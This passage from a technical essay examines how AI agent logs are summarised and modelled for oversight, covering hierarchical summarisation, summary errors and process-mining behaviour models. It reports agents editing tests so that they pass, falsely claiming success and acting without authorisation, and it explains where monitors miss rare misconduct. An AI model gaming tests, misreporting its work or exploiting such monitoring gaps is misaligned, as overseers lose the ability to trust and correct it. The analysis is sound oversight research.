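A company can have another model write the summary directly from the log, but a long log may not fit into one model call. The usual solution is to cut the log into pieces, summarise each piece, merge the summaries into a shorter text, and repeat until one summary remains.

*TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shortens a single run more cautiously. It turns the log into a table with a row for each round and columns for the agent's thought, its action and the result. A model then condenses only the cells longer than 100 words or 1,000 characters. Every round keeps its row, in the original order. In the date-test log, the short action at step 6 would stay unchanged. The result of step 5 is more at risk, because a test program can print pages of output and the model might drop the one line that reports the failure.

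TraceSIR uses further model calls to diagnose each shortened run and separate its main error from secondary ones. To write a report on many runs, it then reduces each run's errors to a single label and counts how often each label occurs. These counts can leave out a rare problem. If a run failed mainly because of a bad search, and the agent also altered a test, the counts would probably include only the bad search.

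The developers tested TraceSIR on 150 failed runs, 50 each from web research, customer service and coding. They compared its reports with reports by Claude Code, running each system with two underlying models. Six specialists scored the reports out of 100 without knowing which system had produced them. With Claude 4.6 as the underlying model, TraceSIR scored 81, 77 and 89 on the three kinds of task, compared with 66, 74 and 77 for Claude Code. Across both underlying models, TraceSIR scored an average of 9.7 points higher. GPT-5 also scored the reports and rated TraceSIR 7.5 points higher, but it gave every report a higher score than the specialists did, including an 81 for one they had scored at 40.

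These results suggest that specialists find TraceSIR's reports more useful, but the comparison covered only twelve reports. The results do not show whether shortening the logs removed anything important, because the specialists scored qualities such as structure, error analysis and practical value, and Yang, Wang and colleagues did not compare TraceSIR with a version that kept the logs at full length. TraceSIR was also given only runs already known to have failed, so the evaluation did not test whether it can find problems in runs that count as successes, such as those where an agent passed its tests by altering them.

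Anthropic uses repeated summarising to look for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer, which it released in October 2024. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the method. A model first condenses each interaction, meaning one prompt and its response, from as many as hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. The summary covers what the user wanted and any real-world effects. Another model call then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and produces an overview of that user's activity, an analysis of possible harms, and citations to representative interactions.

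Besides saving time, the merging can reveal misuse that isn't visible in a single request. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Seeing hundreds of these requests together may help a reviewer tell the two apart.

Anthropic staff compared the summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding whether the use was harmful. These figures include summaries with minor deficiencies and are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model than those now available.

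Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the merged summaries is harder to measure. A reviewer read the merged summary first. If the reviewer agreed that it pointed to misuse, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's other prompts. The team found the merged summaries highly reliable, but this procedure mostly tests whether summaries that point to misuse are correct. It is much worse at detecting what a merged summary missed when it made a user's activity look harmless, because the reviewer then had no reason to read further.

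### How a rare step disappears

Suppose a team summarised the research run of almost 13 million tokens described in the first section. Summarising each piece of 100,000 tokens would give about 130 summaries. Merging these ten at a time would leave 13, then 2, then 1. A detail from the log would have to survive four rounds of summarising to reach the final text.

Imagine that the date-test repair is a small part of this run. The successive summaries might treat it as follows:

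1. First summary: "The agent repaired the date function. The test still failed, so it changed the expected value, and the test passed."
2. First merge: "The agent fixed the date handling and updated its test."
3. Second merge: "The agent fixed several bugs and brought the tests up to date."
4. Last merge: "The agent completed the repairs, and the tests pass."

Each version is a reasonable summary of the one before, but the first merge omits that the agent changed the test after a failed repair. Later merges can't restore this fact because they use only the summaries, not the log.

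If each of four rounds of summarizing keeps a detail with probability q, the detail reaches the final summary with probability q⁴, which is 66% when q is 0.9 and 24% when q is 0.7. In practice, q varies with the detail. A deleted database would probably survive every round because it is obviously important, but an edit to a test is more likely to be dropped because it looks like ordinary work. No published experiment seems to have planted a rare step in a long agent log and followed it through successive merges, so there is no good estimate of q for either kind of detail.

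The first cut can also separate related steps. If it falls between steps 5 and 6, one summary ends with a failing test and the next begins with a routine edit. Merging the summaries can reconnect the failure and the edit only if both summaries kept the relevant detail. Overlapping the pieces would help in this case, but not if the failure and the edit were hundreds of messages apart.

Common behaviour survives merging much better. A click farm leaves similar traces in a large share of a user's interactions, and these may become more noticeable when a model reads the summaries together. Merging therefore suits harm made up of many small acts better than harm done in a single act. Anthropic's method partly addresses this, because a model can also classify each interaction for harm when it writes the first summary. If a reviewer receives those classifications directly, they can see a warning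 about one interaction even if the merged summary omits it.

### Four kinds of error

Summaries can go wrong in at least four ways, each of which could mislead a reviewer of the date-test log.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Omission | "The agent repaired the source and reran the test." |
| Invention | "The agent ran the full set of tests." |
| Wrong order or actor | "The agent corrected the test, then repaired the source." |
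| Attempt reported as a success | "The repair to the source made the test pass." |

A summary that changes the order of an agent's actions can make the agent's conduct appear more innocent. For example, an agent that corrects a test before editing the source code may have noticed a mistake in the test.

The available measurements of omission cover self-reports, which scored high, and summaries of single interactions, for which Anthropic reports 98% completeness. Neither measurement covers summaries merged from many pieces of one agent's log.

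Summaries can include claims that the log does not support. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) studied the summaries that agents write for themselves when their history becomes too long for the model. The software then discards most of the history, and the agent continues from the summary. Chu gave two small open models artificial office and coding tasks with a fixed record of what they were allowed to do. The agents stated a restriction that the record did not support in 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's. They claimed a permission they did not have in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively.

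These are probably underestimates. Chu had two AI readers check only the summaries that a simple rule had flagged, and people who read a sample of the same material found unsupported statements more often than the AI readers did. Chu also cites a report in which OpenAI flagged 2.15% of the summaries of this kind that one of its models wrote during training, and 0.27% of another's, for containing instructions to hide failures or invent missing data.

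Even when summaries rarely invent facts, those inventions can affect what an agent does. In one of Chu's runs, a person approved a renaming and withdrew the approval two steps later. The agent's summary presented the approval as still valid, subject to a condition. Chu restarted the agent from this summary four times, and it carried out the renaming twice. When Chu replaced the sentence with neutral text, the agent carried out the renaming in none of four runs. Across 120 runs in two sets of such tests, replacing the false approvals reduced the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 24 to 7. Chu had not planned this pooled comparison, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48.

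The agent's summary correctly reported the approval but left out its withdrawal, which made it seem that the approval still stood. A human reviewer who relied on the same summary would also conclude that the renaming was authorised.

Summaries can put events in the wrong order or credit them to the wrong actor. The best figures come from Yang, He and colleagues, who examined 339 claims that developers had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 3.8% misreported whether or when an action happened, or what it changed. Another 8.3% credited real information or work to the wrong source, object or version. In one case, an agent reported that its fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had been closed and its changes merged more than an hour before the fix existed.

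No one seems to have measured how often a second model's summary names the wrong agent or reverses two steps. This gap matters for runs with dozens of sub-agents. The nearest evidence comes from tests that ask a model to identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. *FALAT* (2026) reports best results of 73.0% for the agent and 29.1% for the step on a set of hand-crafted logs. Assigning responsibility for a failure is probably harder than reporting who did what, so these figures are not estimates of how often summaries are wrong.

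**Some summaries report an attempt as a success.** Yang, He and colleagues classified 69.3% of the 339 disputed claims as overstated success, and many of these accompanied real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to a different place from the one the developer had asked for. Tang and colleagues found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.6% of 16,118 episodes in which developers corrected or objected to an agent. Its share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while problems overall became less frequent. The growth was not statistically significant within either code-editor or command-line sessions alone, so a change in how people use agents may explain some of it.

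Both of these figures depend on a developer noticing the problem. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, instead compared agents' claims with the actual results in a simulated customer-service benchmark. Agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of failed runs on airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% on telecom tasks. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks could check the result independently, which may have discouraged false claims, but one domain isn't enough evidence to establish this. The rate of false claims also varied widely between models, from 13% of failed runs for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

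These percentages count only failures. Across all 9,876 runs, including successful ones, agents falsely claimed success in about 6%. In a second benchmark, which used older models, agents falsely claimed success in 76% of the failed runs where they gave an explicit verdict. Advani excluded agent designs that always recorded success when they finished, so the 76% figure covers only part of that benchmark.

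A model that summarizes a log may repeat the agent's mistakes. Advani found that LLM judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent had completed the task. If the summarizing model does the same, its summary will look to the reviewer like independent confirmation when it only repeats the agent's own claim.

### Which omissions matter

Omission is arguably not a fault, because any summary shorter than the log has to leave something out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich themselves acknowledge that a report covering every action would be as long as the log. A developer who asked for a bug fix doesn't need a list of the 40 files the agent opened while looking for the bug.

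The objection is correct about omission as a simple count. A better measure would include only the log entries that the reviewer would have acted on. For the date-test log, these are the failed run at step 5 and the edit to the test at step 6. Compare the agent's report with an alternative:

- "Fixed the date bug; all tests pass."
- "The test still failed after my fix, so I changed its expected value."

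Each summary contains two claims that match two of the seven actions, so omission is 0.71 for both, even though the first covers neither of the entries that matter and the second covers both.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that a reader can do little to detect a fault when the log entry that would reveal it is missing. In a simulated support desk, an agent is supposed to check whether a customer is eligible before issuing a refund. Mohammadi took correct runs and inserted faults, such as skipping this check, that left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A model that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often. When the same model read every step with instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100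 correct runs. Mohammadi designed the faults this way, so the experiment doesn't show how often real agents' faults leave the reply unchanged.

Someone has to decide which entries matter before a model writes the summary, and reviewers' needs differ. A developer may want to hear about altered tests, while a security team may care more about passwords the agent read. Anthropic gives its summarising model a list of harmful behaviours with examples, and also instructs it to report harmful use that the list does not cover. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list had not precisely described. A company could give similar instructions for agent logs, such as to always report a failed check and what the agent did next.

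Training agents to avoid false claims would not solve the problem. Yang, He and colleagues warn that a score that counts only false claims rewards an agent for leaving things out. They describe an agent that claimed to have updated seven places in a program but had finished only six. Deleting the claim would remove the error, but it would also remove the information about the six completed updates. Listing those six and flagging the seventh as unfinished would be more useful. The researchers recommend that a report state which version of the work each claim concerns, how the agent checked it, which record supports it and what remains unverified. They have not tested whether this improves developers' decisions.

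An evidence link, a pointer from a statement to the log entries that support it, makes false claims easier to catch. A reviewer who follows the link from "All tests pass" and finds a text search instead of a test run knows something is wrong. Links don't help with omissions, because there is no statement to link from. Reading a random sample of the log offers some protection, but not much when the important step is rare. In the research run, the main agent made 554 tool calls, so a sample of 20 would have a 3.6% chance of including any particular one. A software search for test edits after a failed run, as in the previous section, would cover all 554 calls, and no merging step could drop its matches. But it would find only the patterns that someone has thought to specify.

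## How is one model of behaviour built from many logs?

A behaviour model is a single graph of states and transitions built from many logs. It shows the paths the agent usually takes, where runs branch or loop, and how often each of these occurs. A reviewer who doesn't yet know which patterns to search for can start with this graph.

Suppose an agent has repaired 100 failing tests, and software has labelled the actions in each log using four labels. FAIL and PASS are test runs that failed or passed, SOURCE is an edit to the source, and TEST is an edit to the test. To keep the example short, there is no label for reading files. The agent took three paths across the 100 logs.

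| Path | Logs |
|---|---|
| FAIL, SOURCE, PASS | 60 |
| FAIL, SOURCE, FAIL, SOURCE, PASS | 20 |
| FAIL, SOURCE, FAIL, TEST, PASS | 20 |

The third path is the date-test log without its file reads. With only three paths, this table would be enough for a reviewer. But in a real collection, almost every log has its own sequence of labels, so a table of paths would be nearly as long as the logs.

### Counting which label follows which

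The simplest behaviour model is a directly-follows graph, which comes from process mining. It has one node for each label, and an arrow from one label to another if the second comes straight after the first in any log. Each arrow shows the number of times this happened.

| From | To | Count | Share of departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL | SOURCE | 120 | 86% |
| FAIL | TEST | 20 | 14% |
| SOURCE | PASS | 80 | 67% |
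| SOURCE | FAIL | 40 | 33% |
| TEST | PASS | 20 | 100% |

The graph clearly shows the loop from FAIL to SOURCE and back, and the branch where the agent edits the test. But the 14% on that branch is misleading, because the graph's single FAIL node averages two situations. The agent never edited a test after the first failure, but did so half the time after a failure that followed an attempted repair.

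*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs of this kind from conversations with customer-service agents. The method uses only the chat, not the agent's tool calls. A language model reads all the conversations, writes a shared list of activities such as "request confirmation", and labels each of the agent's replies with one of them. Each arrow records what the customer did between the two activities, such as answering "yes". The graph for an airline agent has 46 activities and 54 transitions.

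They use the graph to find points where the agent ought to check something before it proceeds, and write tests for those points. One test might try to get a booking cancelled before the customer has confirmed. Across four agents, the tests covered an average of 38.8 to 46.0 distinct checkpoints per agent. Tests that a model wrote from the conversations alone covered 0.6 to 9.6 fewer. The graph therefore brought out structure that the model had partly missed in the conversations, but this doesn't show that it would help a person in the same way.

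*Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) builds each node from the model calls that share a system prompt, rather than from one kind of action, so the graph shows how work passes between an agent's components. This helps a developer decide which component's instructions to change. It is less useful for finding altered tests, because one component may make every edit, which puts test edits and other edits in the same node.

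### Merging states with similar futures

A model needs more than one state with the same label to distinguish the first failure from a later one. State merging starts from the most detailed model possible, a prefix tree, in which logs share a branch until their labels differ. The numbers show how many logs reach each state.

```
FAIL (100)
└─ SOURCE (100)
   ├─ PASS (60)
   └─ FAIL (40)
      ├─ SOURCE (20)
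      │  └─ PASS (20)
      └─ TEST (20)
         └─ PASS (20)
```

Each of the eight states stands for a complete history, so the tree reproduces every log exactly. A tree built from real logs would be far too large to read, so the next step is to merge states that have the same label and similar futures.

A widely used algorithm for this is ALERGIA, which Carrasco and Oncina published in 1994. Suppose that n₁ logs continue from one state and f₁ of them have a particular label next, while the corresponding numbers for another state are n₂ and f₂. The two frequencies count as compatible if

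|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂).

The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality. A frequency observed in n independent trials differs from the true probability by more than √(ln(2/α)/(2n)) with a probability of at most α. The test calculates this allowance for each of the two states and adds the results. A lower α gives a larger allowance, so more states merge.

*Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) uses the same formula, with ε in place of α, in a version of ALERGIA for systems that respond to inputs. Two states must pass the test for every possible next label, and so must all pairs of corresponding states that come after them. If no log continues from one of the states, the pair counts as compatible because there is no evidence against it. The original ALERGIA also compares how often logs end at each state.

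The algorithm works outwards from the start of the tree and keeps a list of states for the final model. It compares each new state with those on the list. If it finds a compatible one, it redirects the new state's incoming arrow to it and combines what follows the two states. Otherwise it adds the new state to the list. Finally, it divides the counts to get probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

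With α = 0.05, the first factor in the formula is 1.36. TEST follows one FAIL state in 0 of 100 logs and the other in 20 of 40, a difference of 0.50. This is above the threshold of 1.36 × (0.10 + 0.16) = 0.35, so the two states stay separate. PASS follows one SOURCE state in 60 of 100 logs and the other in 20 of 20, a difference of 0.40. This is below the threshold of 0.44, so these two states merge. The three PASS states also merge, because nothing follows any of them.

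| State | What comes next |
|---|---|
| First FAIL | SOURCE 100% |
| SOURCE | PASS 67%, later FAIL 33% |
| Later FAIL | SOURCE 50%, TEST 50% |
| TEST | PASS 100% |
| PASS | End of log |

This five-state model shows that the agent edits the test after half of its failed repairs, which the directly-follows graph did not show. Merging the SOURCE states also created a loop that permits any number of failed repairs, so the model allows sequences that are in none of the logs.

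The same behaviour gives a different model if there are fewer logs. With ten logs in the same proportions, the threshold for the FAIL states is 1.11. Two frequencies can't differ by more than 1, so the states always merge, and the result is again the directly-follows graph. The two kinds of failure separate only at about 50 logs. A reviewer who sees a single FAIL state can't tell whether the agent treats all failures alike or whether there were too few logs to show a difference.

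With plenty of data, the method can work well. Mao and colleagues tested it on a simulated slot machine with a known design. In the largest test, 180,755 sequences produced a tree of more than 1.1 million states, which the algorithm reduced to 1,727, the same number as in the original design.

They then made two symbols look identical in the record, although the symbols affected the odds differently. In one situation the true probability of a winning combination was 30%, but the learned model's estimate was 4.5%. More data couldn't fix this, because the record no longer contained the distinction. The same could happen with agents' logs if one label covers both source edits and test edits.

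Mao and colleagues choose α by trying several values and keeping the one with the best score on a measure that rewards fit to the data and penalises model size. *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (2016) describes a related algorithm, AALERGIA, in which a larger ε leads to more merging, the opposite of the effect in the formula above. An analyst who copies a value from one tool to another could therefore get a much coarser model without noticing.

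AALpy is an open-source library for learning models of this kind. Its test for merging states, described in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025), is also based on Hoeffding's bound, but it compares each state with the merged group it would join, whereas Mao and colleagues compare pairs of states in the original tree. *FlexFringe* (2022), which describes another software package, notes that testing each pair separately may keep some states from merging and leave the model larger than necessary. It offers a single test for the whole merge as an alternative.

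### ATLAS: from agents' logs to a Markov chain

In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) apply state merging to the logs of an AI agent that tests computer security. They ran the agent 20 times on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable test machines, with a limit of 20 turns per run, and learned a separate model of its behaviour for each machine. The agent used the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash, which also labelled the logs.

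The labelling has three stages:

1. The model reads the interactions from all the runs and proposes categories. An action category describes what the agent did, sometimes with its target. An observation category describes the value of the output, such as a discovery or an error, and the part of the system it concerned.
2. The model merges categories that mean the same thing, which gives a shorter vocabulary.
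3. The model goes through each run again and gives every step one action category and one observation category from this vocabulary. If its answer has the wrong format, the software asks it to try again.

The software then marks the last observation in each run as a success or a failure and passes the sequences to AALpy's version of ALERGIA. Each state in the resulting Markov chain is labelled with an action and an observation, so the chain describes the agent and the machine together. A transition may be rare because the agent seldom chooses that action or because the machine seldom responds in that way.

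For one machine, the chain showed that the agent usually began by gathering information and that it often produced a malformed command after one kind of observation. Once the agent had seen the information it needed, it succeeded on the next step 30% of the time and explored further the other 70%. These proportions would be hard to get from reading a few logs.

All the observed paths in that model ended in success. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues present this as relevant to whether the agent's approach always works, but 20 runs are too few to show that it does. Even if all 20 succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

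The researchers also wanted to know why the agent ran a redundant command when it already had the information it needed. The model showed that such commands were common, but the researchers acknowledge that it did not explain them.

Some of the learned chains were too large to take in at a glance. The researchers reduced one from 57 states to 7 by keeping only the states on paths from the start to success and removing loops. To reduce another from 41 states to 7, they kept only the most probable transitions out of each state, dropped states that could no longer lead to success, and merged each group of states that could all reach one another (one group had 11) into a single state.

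Lopez-Miguel and colleagues warn that collapsing can hide important steps. In the second chain, the group of 11 included reading a particular file, a step that mattered for success. Collapsing the five-state test-repair model would cause the same problem. SOURCE and the later FAIL can each lead to the other, so they would become one state. A reviewer would still see that the agent sometimes edits the test, but not that it does so only after a failed repair.

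The other method may be riskier for oversight. The shortest path to a passing test is FAIL, SOURCE, PASS, so a reduction that kept only the shortest paths to success would remove the test edit. These reductions are reasonable for explaining how the agent succeeds, which is what Lopez-Miguel and colleagues designed them to do. A reviewer looking for misconduct would need to choose a different end point, such as "edits a test", and extract the paths that lead to it.

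The number of runs also limits how much history the chains can capture. In a tree built from 20 logs, no state can have more than 20 logs continuing from it. With α = 0.05, the test would then keep two states with the same label separate only if two frequencies differed by at least 61 percentage points. Even α = 1, the highest value Mao and colleagues allow, would require a difference of at least 26 points. These thresholds apply when the test compares pairs of states in the original tree. If ATLAS used similar settings, probably most of the 57 states reflect the number of different label pairs and only a few reflect earlier differences between runs.

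ATLAS is a proof of concept that uses one kind of agent and short runs. Its developers plan user studies but have not yet tested whether people find the models understandable or useful. They also expect that long logs and varied tasks may cause difficulties.

### How much of the past matters

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) make the simpler assumption that the next step depends only on the current state, as in a directly-follows graph. Their method, TraceToChain, describes each step by features such as the type of tool and any error code, then groups similar steps into clusters, each of which becomes one state. The first and later failures would therefore share a state unless their features placed them in different clusters.

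The method adds one to every transition count before calculating probabilities. If c is the number of times the agent went from state i to state j, n is the number of times it left state i, and m is the number of states, the estimated probability is

(c + 1) / (n + m + 2).

The 2 is for the two ways a run can end, success and failure. In the test-repair example, with PASS as the successful ending, m is 3. FAIL never comes straight after FAIL in the logs, but the model would give this transition a probability of 0.7% with 100 logs and 5% with 10. This makes sense for estimating reliability, because something that hasn't happened yet may still be possible. A reviewer who wants a record of behaviour should look at the original counts instead.

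TraceToChain has the advantage of testing its assumption that an agent's next state depends only on its current one. One test compares the chain with a version that uses the two most recent states, and another compares the predicted number of steps to success with the observed number. Tran-Truong and Le generated 15 sets of artificial logs in which the last two states mattered. The first test rejected the simpler chain in all 15 sets and the second in none, so a model can evidently predict how many steps an agent needs to succeed while misdescribing how it moves between states.

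The first test also covers too few steps in some cases. If the agent reads two files between a failed run and an edit to the test code, the failure is too far back to be included. State merging can in principle preserve the distinction between edits that follow a failure and those that don't, because each state in the prefix tree represents the whole history. In practice, extra steps spread the logs over more branches, so each state has fewer logs and is more likely to be merged.

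Tran-Truong and Le evaluated the full method on seven more artificial collections. They fitted the chains to half of the logs and used them to predict the share of runs in the other half that would succeed within a given number of steps. The predictions were off by at most 5.3 percentage points. They say this doesn't show that real agents' logs fit the assumption. The artificial logs came from processes that satisfied it, and the public logs they considered did not yet have suitable step-by-step features.

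*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani and colleagues, 2026) defines states through conditions. According to Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, it uses decision trees to derive these conditions from the logs and builds a Markov decision process for checking agents while they run. In such a process, the next state depends on the current state and the chosen action, so earlier events matter only if a condition records them. A condition such as "a repair has already failed" would separate the two kinds of failure without the model having to store the whole run.

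### Which order is necessary

All these models treat the order of actions in a log as meaningful. Some of that order may be arbitrary, since an agent that needs two files has to open one first.

In *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) try to separate necessary order from accidental order by inferring a partial order, a set of rules about which actions must come before others. In one example, an agent sets up cloud servers. After creating a network, it can create a virtual switch and a security group in either order. It must create the group before setting the group's rules, and it needs both the switch and the rules before it can start a server.

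The method assumes that at each step the agent chooses among the actions whose prerequisites are complete. It gives more weight to actions that many later actions depend on, and it makes a small allowance for actions taken out of order. In this model, the next action therefore depends on which earlier actions are finished, not on their order.

A partial order omits much of what a reviewer might want. It has no loops, so it treats each repetition of an action as a separate occurrence. It also doesn't show how often the agent took each path. The method learns only from successful runs, so the model may contain nothing about how an agent fails.

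Above all, the logs have to vary. If the agent always happened to create the switch first, no one could tell from the logs that the order was optional. Li and colleagues measure variety as the share of pairs of independent actions that appear in both orders somewhere in the logs. In their cloud tasks, raising this share from 80% to 90% increased the F1 score for recovering the true dependencies from 0.41 to 0.87.

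Some of the rules it infers are also false. For a scientific workflow with 41 tasks, the method found 44 of the 48 true dependencies but added 20 that did not exist. Li and colleagues accept this because they use the model to run workflows automatically, and an unnecessary rule only slows the work, while a missing one can make it crash. For a reviewer, though, an unnecessary rule is a false statement about the agent's work, and nearly a third of the rules here were false.

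*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need varied logs because it traces data. The prototype records which files and other data each tool call used and produced, links the calls through that data, and combines the graphs of several runs where they share tools, data or structure. Two reads that don't depend on each other have no arrow between them, even if the agent always does them in the same order. It is less clear how well this captures decisions. In the date-test log, the failed run at step 5 probably prompted the edit at step 6, but a graph would connect them only if the failure message the agent read were recorded as an input to the edit.

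## When does a generalisation describe behaviour that never occurred?

The five-state model of test repairs in the previous section allows any number of failed repairs in a row, although no log contained more than one. A description or model overgeneralises when it includes behaviour that appears in none of the logs it was based on. This case is mild, but a worse one could lead a reviewer to conclude that an agent leaked passwords when it had not.

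### A path that no run took

Suppose an agent maintains a company's software. In half of its runs, it reads a file of credentials (passwords and access keys), runs the tests and commits its change (saves it to the project's history). In the other half, it reads some documentation, runs the tests and uploads a file. Both kinds of run can be innocent, since the tests may need a database password and the uploaded file may be a new version of the manual. A run in which the agent read the credentials and later uploaded a file would be much more worrying, because the file might contain the credentials.

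The agent never did this. A directly-follows graph includes the path anyway, because it has only one node for running the tests.

| From | To | Share of departures |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Read credentials | 50% |
| Start | Read documentation | 50% |
| Read credentials | Run tests | 100% |
| Read documentation | Run tests | 100% |
| Run tests | Commit | 50% |
| Run tests | Upload a file | 50% |

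The probability of a path is the product of the shares along it. For "read credentials, run tests, upload a file", this is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. The path "read documentation, run tests, commit" also has a probability of 0.25, so half of the total probability belongs to paths that never occurred. Each arrow is correct but covers only two neighbouring actions, so the graph no longer shows which beginning went with which ending.

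Van der Aalst's *On the Representational Bias in Process Mining* gives an example with the same structure. In his log, 20 cases follow the sequence a, c, d and 30 follow b, c, e. Many notations for drawing a process can't express a choice after c that depends on what came before c, so a model in one of them also allows a, c, e. He then adds three cases that mix the two sequences, one of which is a, c, e, and the model keeps the same shape. Multiplying the share of cases that start with a by the share that end with e gives a, c, e a probability of 24% before the extra cases, when it had never happened, and 23% afterwards, when it had happened in 1 case out of 53. A reader who has only the graph can't tell whether a, c, e ever happened.

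Directly-follows graphs can also show repetition that never happened. If two actions occur in both orders, arrows run both ways between them and form a loop. *Discovering Directly-Follows Graph Model for Acyclic Processes* (2025) gives an example from student attendance in which the graph contains cycles although each student attends each class only once. In *A practitioner's guide to process mining* (van der Aalst, 2019), the graph of 10,000 simulated cases has a loop between paying and confirming a request, although neither happened twice in any case. An agent that reads two files once per run, in either order, would produce a similar loop, and a reviewer might think the agent was stuck rereading them.

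### How many runs keep the paths apart

State merging can avoid the false path because it starts with separate states for tests that follow credentials and tests that follow documentation. ALERGIA merges these states if the frequencies of their next actions differ by less than a limit, which falls as the number of runs grows. In the example, the agent commits in all of the credentials runs and none of the documentation runs, so the frequencies differ by 1, the largest possible difference.

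| Runs of each kind | Limit at α = 0.05 | The two states |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.21 | merge |
| 7 | 1.03 | merge |
| 8 | 0.96 | stay separate |
| 10 | 0.86 | stay separate |

With five runs of each kind, the false path appears even though the two kinds of run have nothing in common after the tests. It disappears with eight runs of each kind, or with five if the analyst sets α to 0.17 instead of 0.05. An alarming path can therefore depend on a setting that few readers of the finished graph would think to ask about. But with a higher α, chance differences split states that belong together.

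Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. Suppose the agent commits after 70% of its credentials runs and 30% of its documentation runs, and uploads a file after the rest. The frequencies differ by 0.4, and the states stay separate only with about 47 or more runs of each kind. The worrying path, from credentials to an upload, does occur here in 15% of all runs, but its frequency in a merged model would be 25%.

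These numbers matter for ATLAS because it had only 20 runs for each model. If the 20 runs split evenly between two routes to the same kind of step, the test keeps the routes apart only if their next actions differ in frequency by at least 86 percentage points. If they split 15 to 5, they must differ by 100 points. The test always merges a route taken in four or fewer runs with the more common one, whatever the agent did next. Rare behaviour, which is often what a reviewer is looking for, is therefore the most likely to be attached to the wrong beginning or ending.

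These figures are only a guide, because ATLAS's software compares states somewhat differently and never merges states with different labels. Still, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues do not report how much behaviour their models include that is not in the logs. A reader of their 57-state model can't tell which of its paths the agent took.

### Four measures of a behaviour model

Process-mining researchers usually judge a model on four qualities. In *Foundations of Process Discovery*, van der Aalst defines them roughly as follows:

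- Fitness is the share of the observed behaviour that the model allows.
- Precision is the share of the behaviour allowed by the model that the logs contain.
- Generalisation is the probability that new, unseen cases will fit the model.
- Simplicity is how small and easy to understand the model is.

A model can easily do well on some of these measures and badly on the rest. In his paper on representational bias, van der Aalst compares four models of 1,391 requests for compensation, which followed 21 different sequences. A model that allows only the most common sequence is simple and precise, but it covers only 455 of the requests, a fitness of 33%. A model that lists all 21 sequences has perfect fitness and precision, but it is large and allows no new ones.

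A "flower" model allows every action at any time. Its name comes from its diagram, in which the actions surround a central point like petals. The model is simple and has perfect fitness, but it would fit almost any other log just as well. *Precision and Fitness in Object-Centric Process Mining* (2021) scores one such model at 1 for fitness and 0.25 for precision. Van der Aalst's preferred model for the compensation requests does well on all four qualities.

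Measuring precision is difficult because a model with a loop allows infinitely many sequences, and no log can contain them all. A common solution is to count escaping edges. For every beginning of a run in the logs, the analyst lists the actions that the model allows next and checks which of them the agent ever took at that point. An allowed action that never followed that beginning is an escaping edge. Tax, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *The Imprecisions of Precision Measures in Process Mining*, show the calculation, which works like this for the merged credentials model and 50 runs of each kind:

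| Beginning of the run | Runs | Actions allowed next | Actions seen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Credentials | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Documentation | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Credentials, tests | 50 | 2 | 1 |
| Documentation, tests | 50 | 2 | 1 |

Multiplied by the number of runs, the counts add up to 400 for the actions seen and 500 for the actions allowed, so precision is 400/500 = 0.8. Fitness is 1.0, because the model can reproduce all 100 runs. A flower model of the same five actions would have a precision of about 0.27, if the count stops where each run ends.

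The model's precision of 0.8 looks respectable even though half of its probability belongs to paths that never happened. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses fitness and precision to compare one language model's reasoning with another's. Its precision formula averages over actions and would give 0.83 here instead. Counting whole sequences gives 0.5, since the model allows four and the logs contain two. Researchers without a clear use case commonly take the harmonic mean of fitness and precision, according to *Discovering Process Models With Long-Term Dependencies While Providing Guarantees* (2022). For this model, a fitness of 1.0 and a precision of 0.8 give a harmonic mean of 0.89.

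Precision also rises as runs get longer. Suppose each run begins with 97 further steps, identical every time. These steps add equally to the actions seen and the actions allowed, so precision rises to 0.99, but the model still gives the worrying path a probability of 0.25. A high precision score for a model of long agent runs is therefore weak evidence that any particular path in it occurred.

Precision measures also have technical problems. Tax and colleagues set out five requirements for such a measure and found that no existing measure quantified precision consistently. With one version of escaping edges, two drawings of the same flower model scored 0.33 and 0.52. A stricter model, in which every sequence has to start with the same action, scored 0.44, below the second drawing. In another case, adding a sequence to the log that the model already allowed lowered the model's precision from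 0.75 to 0.71, although the log now covered more of what the model permits.

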